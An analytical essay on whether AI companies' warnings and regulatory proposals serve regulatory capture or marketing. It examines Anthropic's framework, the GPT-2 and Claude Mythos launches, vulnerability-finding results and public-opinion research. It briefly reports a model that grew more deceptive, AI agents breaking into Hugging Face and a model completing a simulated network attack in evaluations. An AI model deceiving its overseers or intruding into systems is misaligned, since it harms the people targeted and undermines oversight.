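Suppose that obeying a new AI law costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument about audits, which a large company can easily afford and a startup cannot. (The columnist, Erick Erickson, said that Anthropic's own Claude had written nearly all of it.)

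Salop and Scheffman modelled variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Variable costs rise with each unit sold, so they push up competitors' prices. But an annual audit is a fixed cost, the same however much a company sells, so a competitor that stays in business has little reason to charge more. The leader gains only if the cost drives competitors out or stops new ones from starting.

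In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for regulation, the Advanced AI Framework. It would apply only to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations (the individual calculations a computer performs in training). They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This is how the $20 million would fall on five invented companies:

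| Company | Training operations | AI revenue | Research spending | Covered? | Cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 10²⁷ | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | 0.2% |
| Growing developer | 10²⁶ | $600 million | $500 million | Yes | 3.3% |
| Laboratory with few sales | 10²⁶ | $50 million | $1.2 billion | Yes | 40% |
| Startup training its own model | 10²⁶ | $50 million | $200 million | No | 0% |
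| Large seller of small models | 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $300 million | No | 0% |

The startup that would have lost 40% of its revenue now pays nothing. The laboratory with the same revenue pays $20 million, which adds less than 2% to the $1.2 billion it already spends on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the thresholds would capture only a small number of companies.

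The growing developer has more reason to complain. Compliance costs it a share of revenue about 17 times as large as the leader's, and it takes on the whole cost when its revenue passes $500 million. But companies can grow past that point very fast. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. The true cost could be well above $20 million, since Anthropic's proposal includes risk reports every six months, reviews by independent evaluators, and security against both outside attackers and insiders.

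$20 million is trivial for Google or OpenAI, so the price of an audit cannot explain how Anthropic would gain on its main competitors. A standard that Anthropic already met might give it an advantage. When Amodei set out his principles for legislation in November 2026, he said that Anthropic had already taken many of the steps on its own, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Making those steps compulsory could burden his competitors more than Anthropic. But a company that believed in the steps would also take them first and then want others to follow, so the overlap is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

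### Thresholds, open models and lawsuits

Critics reply that the thresholds can change. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency would review them at least once a year, and Anthropic suggested that a test of what models can do might eventually make sense. The computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is also low by current standards. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews put the training of today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote in October 2026 that a draft Anthropic bill with the same threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will pass 10²⁵, and only the revenue and spending tests will exempt them.

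Congress could set those two tests in law so that no agency could lower them. But safety and competition do conflict here. Anthropic is considering a capability test because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If they do, exempting small companies from the law will leave out some of the danger, but including them will burden them.

The draft bill also annoyed people who want strict regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic was on the defensive after the draft leaked. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put the June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking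 for. He took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he found unacceptable.

Erickson's column named Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, because its open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford audits. An order to withdraw a dangerous model would be a bigger problem, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. A closed model with the same abilities might pass the same review, since its developer can monitor how people use it and block some requests. Such a rule would favour Anthropic and OpenAI, but for a reason directly related to safety. Its fairness would depend on how dangerous open models are.

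Sacks added that a startup or other business that fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning it trained the model further, would "presumably" take on all the same duties. The June proposal would exempt a startup that stayed below the revenue and spending limits, but it might cover a large business. A bill could specify in one sentence whether adapting someone else's model counts as developing one.

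Critics also suspect that AI companies want regulation in place of lawsuits. An audit costs about the same however much harm a product does, whereas damages grow with the harm. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability", as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reported. But Anthropic's June proposal explicitly denies companies that comply with the federal rules any immunity, safe harbour or presumption in their favour under state law. A company could still tell a jury that it had passed every federal test. Congress could also add legal protection that Anthropic had not asked for, and critics would have a much better case if Anthropic kept supporting the bill after that.

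Delay is another burden. In August 2026 Sacks compared a plan for a federal oversight body to the DMV, the office where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that China would win while models waited for approval. Waiting would hurt a startup with a single model more than a company with several already on sale. Anthropic listed ways to restrain an agency, such as making it go to court or letting it act only on specified violations. Either would make it harder for officials to keep newcomers out as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. But Anthropic offered these as options, so a legislature could follow its proposal without including them.

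### What the companies have lobbied for

Some experts feared the opposite kind of capture, in which companies get weak rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, whose main worries were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Such interviews are evidence of what informed people suspect, not of how often it happens. Still, a company can benefit from winning a weak rule that replaces a strict one, as well as from winning a strict rule that hurts its competitors.

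The first big legislative fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's Amodei wrote one public letter asking for changes that would have limited enforcement before any harm occurred, and a second saying that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He later said he had mixed feelings because rules written too early might demand useless work and miss the real risks. A company trying to burden startups would more likely have supported the original version, but one trying to avoid strict rules for itself might have acted much as Anthropic did.

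OpenAI was also less supportive of SB 53 than Anthropic was, and said only after the bill had passed that it could accept it. Amodei says Anthropic later helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both of which require transparency from developers. In Massachusetts, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a proposal that large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

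The companies have also differed on preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. For three years, the act would override state laws on the development of AI models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

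In its framework, published six days after the draft, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. OpenAI had released its blueprint two days before the draft. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan found that the blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and evaluators on which the federal system would depend. A company hoping to escape strict state laws would write such a blueprint. A company sincerely worried about complying with 50 different laws might do so too, but it would have less reason to leave the federal tests vague.

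A company that wanted to burden small competitors would oppose exemptions for them, favour an agency with wide discretion over who may release a model, and seek protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's published positions are mostly the opposite, which is some evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. They are weaker evidence about its aims towards Google, OpenAI and Meta, because Anthropic gives up little by exempting startups if it is more worried about larger competitors.

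How a company reacts when a rule hurts it is more telling. When the White House took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. According to FGS Global, it argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A critic could say that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block only other companies' models. However, officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the models' safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible, so even a very cautious company could have objected. A fairer test would be a block that followed Anthropic's own proposal, after an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic fought that block without showing what the evaluator had got wrong, Sacks would have much stronger evidence than he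 has now.

Legislators can also compare what a company publishes with what its lobbyists hand out in private. On the day Amodei published his legislative principles in November, Sacks asked whether he knew what his lobbyists had been pushing for. A gap between Anthropic's public and private positions would count heavily against it, because lobbyists do not expect the public to read their drafts. But in June Anthropic had already published the 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks objected to.

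## Warnings of danger read as advertising

A company can also profit from a warning that never leads to a law. When it says that its new model could break into banks, it is also saying that the model is very good with code. Some of the people who hear this will want to buy the model, invest in the company or work there. The argument has three steps:

1. People take a product's danger as a sign of its power.
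2. Power attracts customers, investors and staff.
3. So an AI company gains by making its products sound dangerous.

A warning can benefit a company and still be accurate, because a company with a truly dangerous product would gain from the same warning. Critics who read these warnings as advertising usually add that the companies exaggerate, but somebody has to test the products to find out whether they do.

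### From GPT-2 to "doom marketing"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of a text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported record scores on several language tests, explained why outsiders could have only a much smaller model, and ended that explanation with the words "we're hiring". Its seven authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

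MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said that the decision had catapulted OpenAI into the public eye. According to VentureBeat, critics including François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. A researcher at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recalled that most people working on AI policy approved because they wanted the field to develop habits of caution, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

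OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because until then most people had only had the smaller versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had said from the start that withholding the full model was an experiment and that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

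In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. His main targets were academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and then warned of terrible consequences. Vice later applied the idea to the industry, remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Vinsel's original point still applies, because a journalist who condemns a company for building a terrifying machine also tells readers that the machine works.

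By June 2026, critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're bad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The article mentioned the accusation in connection with a post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. That suggestion would be an odd way to advertise, because slower development would give customers fewer new models to buy.

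### How selling differs from lobbying

Warnings can lead to regulatory capture only if a government acts on them, but they can work as advertising wherever there is an audience, even in a country with no AI law. The two motives should also lead to different behaviour. A company that wanted a law would be most vocal while legislators were debating one, and would stress dangers that its competitors' models shared. If it wanted sales, it would be most vocal when it launched a model and would stress what that model could do, preferring flattering dangers, such as skill at hacking, to embarrassing ones, such as disobedience.

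The companies' record doesn't fit either motive neatly. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive, which few customers would count as a selling point. Clark's 2025 speech dwelt on AI systems that misbehave. Anthropic also kept warning after its warnings had begun to hurt it. When the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said Amodei had brought this on himself, according to Digital Today. Amodei still called for a slowdown three months later, when a company that warned only to sell would have had good reason to stop. One product launch, however, fits the advertising theory very well.

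### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, stated that Mythos could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also stated that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

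Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

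Anthropic's warning also made good advertising. The company described the model as too dangerous for the public, while some of the world's largest companies were already using it and a price list was ready. But Anthropic also let others check its claims in a way that advertisers seldom do. For many flaws that were still secret, it published a hash, a code computed from a document, which changes if anyone alters the document. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company did not make them up afterwards.

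Sam Altman called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing" on a podcast posted on 21 April. According to index.vn, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group and that such marketing helped them justify it, though he allowed that there could be other justifications. Digital Today reported that he also compared the message to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them.

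OpenAI was restricting a security model of its own when Altman made his remark. A week earlier, on 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI released a model with limited access not long after the remark. This was GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure.

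The two companies were restricting different things, so this is less hypocritical than it looks. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general release with safeguards, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the restricted version was meant to be more willing to carry out risky security tasks, but not much more capable. OpenAI also planned to admit thousands of individual defenders, while Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. Altman could therefore consistently object to how few people Anthropic let in, but he had less ground for treating restricted access as a sign of marketing.

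### What testers and maintainers found

The best early evidence about Mythos came from a government body with nothing to sell. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which models had to break into systems and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

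The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network. This finding falls well short of the worst fears about Mythos, but it supports Anthropic's central claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. Even Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for a year, conceded that the cyber findings looked real.

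A second model, GPT-5.5, soon finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in early May. A newer version of Mythos then finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Anthropic had correctly predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread, but anyone who took the launch to mean that only Anthropic could build such a model was proved wrong within a month.

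People still dispute how much good the model has done. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, preserved the count from May, and a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, gives the number of candidates at that time:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
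|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 0.6% of the candidates. That percentage makes the record look worse than it is, because about three quarters of the candidates had gone neither to an outside reviewer nor to a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. Of the 6,376 candidates that outside security firms had reviewed, 94% were real, although that figure includes flaws that were already known and some that maintainers did not think worth fixing.

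The gap between the ledger's 217 patches and the dashboard's 629 is harder to explain. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for recording just 15 more fixes since then, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, which may account for some of the difference. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not explain the gap, but it acknowledges that many flaws reported to maintainers duplicated Anthropic's other findings, and that the company lowered some of its totals as a result.

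Critics have a better case on severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This exaggeration suits Anthropic, but it doesn't disprove the original claim of "thousands". By May, Claude had rated 6,202 open-source flaws high or critical. If maintainers agreed with about half of those ratings, more than 3,000 would remain, not counting the flaws partners found in their own software.

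Those partners' fixes are mostly invisible. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products never appear in Anthropic's ledger. The partners that did publish results reported large numbers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

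Maintainers of open-source software have had worse experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck counted only two that attackers had used. The low count proves little, because attackers would also leave the flaws alone if defenders had fixed them in time.

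The slow repairs weaken Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos more than its claims about what the model could do. Withholding the model gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it. By 7 May OpenAI had made a nearly as capable model generally available, and two weeks later Anthropic knew of only 97 patches in open-source projects. Large companies that could repair their own code probably gained much more from the head start than volunteers did.

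### Who might buy because of fear

AI companies differ greatly in how much they talk about danger, though all of them should do it if it sells AI. Digital Today reported that the Financial Times had counted words about risk, regulation and safety in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public communications in 2026. Anthropic and Amodei used about 5 such words per 1,000, and OpenAI and Altman used 0.6. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times, and OpenAI used it 30 times. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic had a security project to describe and the count included "vulnerability". The rest may reflect different beliefs or different customers.

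Business customers who value Anthropic's focus on safety are mostly paying for reliable models, not for warnings. Security tools are the exception, because a company that believes AI will soon find every flaw in its software has an excellent reason to buy an AI that finds them first. The same May update that warned of cheap attacks on flawed software also promoted Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool for business customers that the company said had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Altman's bomb joke fits this kind of sale well, but it would fit OpenAI's competing tool, Codex Security, nearly as well.

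The timing suggests that the warnings may have raised Anthropic's valuation, but it proves little. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed confidentially to go public, within two months of launching Mythos. Its revenue had also been growing extremely fast since long before the launch, and that alone could explain investors' enthusiasm. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that Mythos was dangerous and that it was good at programming, so anyone trying to show that the warnings raised the valuation would have to separate the effects of the two.

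Warnings may also be aimed at recruits, judging by the last line of the GPT-2 announcement, and Amodei says that responsible practices brought people to Anthropic, though neither is hiring data. A company could test whether warnings attract recruits by asking new employees what they had read before applying, and comparing those who joined to work on safety with those who joined to build powerful models. Evidence that warnings attracted the second group would better support the advertising theory, because sincere warnings would attract the first group too.

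Warnings of danger seem least likely to work as advertising to the general public. Fast Company argued that fear was a losing brand strategy, citing a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It contrasted AI companies with Apple, which did not launch the iPhone by dwelling on its possible harms. However, people can dislike a technology and still pay for it, and Quinnipiac University surveys found that opinions of AI worsened while its use rose. Amodei also disputes that warnings are the cause, writing that people think badly of AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

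### The lesson from the airlines

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, made the most developed argument that warnings repel the public. Airlines learned that reassuring passengers about safety makes them think of crashes. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, they followed unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it promoted its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the bombing finally convinced the industry to give up the word "safe".

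Gioino thought Anthropic was making the same mistake. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping on the street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had taken it for satire. Gioino thought such images impress engineers, business buyers and investors, who see them as a sign of diligence, but make everyone else think that all AI companies are leading them into a dystopia.

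She gave no sales figures, and the comparison is weak. An airline passenger would die in the crash, whereas the buyer of a model that can hack is mostly worried about what it would do in other people's hands. A tendency to crash is also no sign of a good plane, but an AI model's danger and usefulness can come from the same ability, which is why the advertising theory is plausible. The airline comparison works better for dangers that would fall on the customer, such as a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, and companies have little to gain from publicising those.

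### Warnings to shareholders

A company has to be more careful about what it says when selling shares than when selling subscriptions. US law makes it liable to buyers of the shares if its registration statement, the document it files for the sale, misstates or omits an important fact. So if Anthropic's executives privately thought AI was harmless and warned about it only to attract attention, repeating those warnings in the 93 pages of risks in its October filing might seem foolish.

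However, the law discourages silence much more than excessive caution. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but they would struggle to show that a warning about a disaster that never came had cost them anything. Courts are also less willing to hold a company liable for an optimistic forecast if it came with specific warnings. Lawyers therefore have reason to include remote dangers, whatever the executives believe, and the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely any of them is.

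The filing is more useful as evidence about whether fear helps sell products, since the risks it lists include backlash and sweeping regulation, which naturally follow when the public is frightened. A company could still expect warnings to win some customers while losing others. A better test would be the passages in which a company explains why customers choose it, because it has every reason to boast there and can be sued if the boasts are false.

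### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harms?

A related complaint is that warnings about future disasters distract people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or discriminating against job applicants. Such a distraction would suit AI companies, because saying that AI might one day take over the world makes their products sound impressive, while discrimination against job applicants is a defect that someone could sue over today. In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, an editorial in the journal Nature made this complaint and told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

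In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about the distant ones.

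This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that ordinary people forget about present harms because they have heard of worse ones. It doesn't address every version, because the participants read a few headlines rather than years of coverage and could worry about as many things as they liked. A legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a newspaper editor with one free page or a foundation with a fixed budget. Most of the policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed in 2024 thought that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, which has room for only a few issues.

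Defenders of the warnings reply that the same rules often serve both purposes. An outside auditor with access to a company's models can look for discrimination as well as hacking skill, and a law that protects whistleblowers protects them whatever they report. But whether a rule does both depends on how legislators write it. Anthropic's proposal in June would have had evaluators look for catastrophic risks in the largest models, so it would have done little for someone unfairly rejected by a small company's hiring software.

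## What polls and experiments show about how audiences judge motives

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of existential risks were a marketing stunt, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). He concluded that the sceptics were a loud minority and that the public largely believed what AI leaders said. The first conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because people who did not call the warnings a stunt may have been unsure or suspected another motive, such as a wish for favourable laws.

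Americans seem to be more suspicious when AI companies propose rules than when they issue warnings. In June the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about regulations AI companies had suggested for their own industry. In its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% did not know enough to say. The gap between 43% and 26% is only a rough guide, because the two surveys asked different people different questions in different months. Still, it would make sense for people to be warier of a request for a law than of a warning, because a company that asks for a law stands to get something specific.

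Among the same respondents, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Anthropic had proposed versions of both measures that month. Many people therefore favoured roughly what a company had proposed while doubting its motives.

Surveys that make people choose one motive can also hide how mixed their views are. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey with the pollster YouGov that let people consider several possible motives. Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain power and to replace workers, and smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks easier. Since each answer drew a majority, many people must have credited the companies with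 both selfish and public-spirited motives.

### Distrusting the speaker and believing the danger

In late September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must distrust AI executives but share the fear those executives express.

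People may believe an executive's warning about a danger and still not trust him to deal with it. In March and April 2026, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. It read them Elon Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation, then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. The firm's report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found that many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about.

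Distrust of AI companies can even make the danger more believable. A technology that might escape control is more frightening in the hands of people who seem reckless or greedy, so a low opinion of Musk or Altman is a reason to worry more. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% of the 1,277 respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This fits the explanation, because their complaint was that the companies did too little about the danger, not that they had made it up.

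Warning people about AI does not seem to earn an executive much trust. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Musk and Altman have both warned about AI for years, but 70% of respondents did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. The figure was 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, whose company's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement (Wilkins 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). People know all three men for much more than their views on AI risk, so the warnings may have raised trust in Musk and Altman a little while other things lowered it.

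American voters are also suspicious of leaders in government and technology who say that AI will benefit everyone, according to Blue Rose Research (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the firm's survey a campaign tool "wearing a white lab coat" in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). The objection is a serious one, since people who commission polls have interests too, and a pollster can get the answer it wants by choosing the question. But other polls support the finding of distrust. Quinnipiac University found plenty of distrust, and Gallup (2026) reported that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

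Research on other industries suggests that distrust of AI companies might make people want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites studies in which people who distrusted industry were more willing to regulate fossil fuels and to punish polluters. AI may be different. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, people who thought AI was risky or who knew more about it were more likely to support regulating it, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If that is right, a company could lose its credibility without weakening public support for the rules it wants. However, these are correlations within one survey, and people who want regulation for other reasons may come to see AI as risky.

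### Why the polls cannot show what caused the fear

The September polls came soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and weeks after the public learned how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This figure doesn't show whether the news changed their minds or whether people who were already worried paid more attention to it.

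Repeated polls suggest that the warnings changed general opinion very little. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, so the true figure may not have moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, neither question was about extinction, and the warnings could have changed beliefs about that risk without changing what people expect from AI day to day.

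People also want slower AI for reasons that have little to do with Amodei's. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. Support for slowing AI can therefore reflect fear of losing a job as well as fear of an AI takeover.

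The public and the companies also rank the dangers differently. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Amodei's September essay gave great weight to the second danger.

### Experiments on speakers with something to gain

Experiments can show causes that polls cannot, because researchers can give everyone the same message and change only what people know about the speaker. The best-known test of whether people trust speakers who argue against their own interest is Walster, Aronson and Abrahams's *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have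 suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly gives the usual interpretation, that people find speakers more trustworthy when those speakers have nothing to gain.

In an experiment reported in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), participants read a politician's speech about a dispute between a company and environmentalists. Beforehand, they learned about either the politician's background, which might have limited what he knew or believed (knowledge bias), or his audience, which might have tempted him to hide his real opinion (reporting bias). This information led them to expect him to take a particular position. Politicians who defied the expectation seemed less biased and changed more minds. Those who told an audience what it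 wanted to hear seemed both more biased and less sincere, whereas a politician whose background explained his view could seem biased but honest.

People suspect AI companies of both biases. A company staffed by people who joined because they feared AI may have a knowledge bias, while Sacks accuses Anthropic of something closer to reporting bias. The experiment also suggests that warnings become less persuasive as audiences come to expect them. An AI executive who called his own product dangerous in 2019 defied expectations, but by 2026 people who followed the subject expected Amodei to warn about AI.

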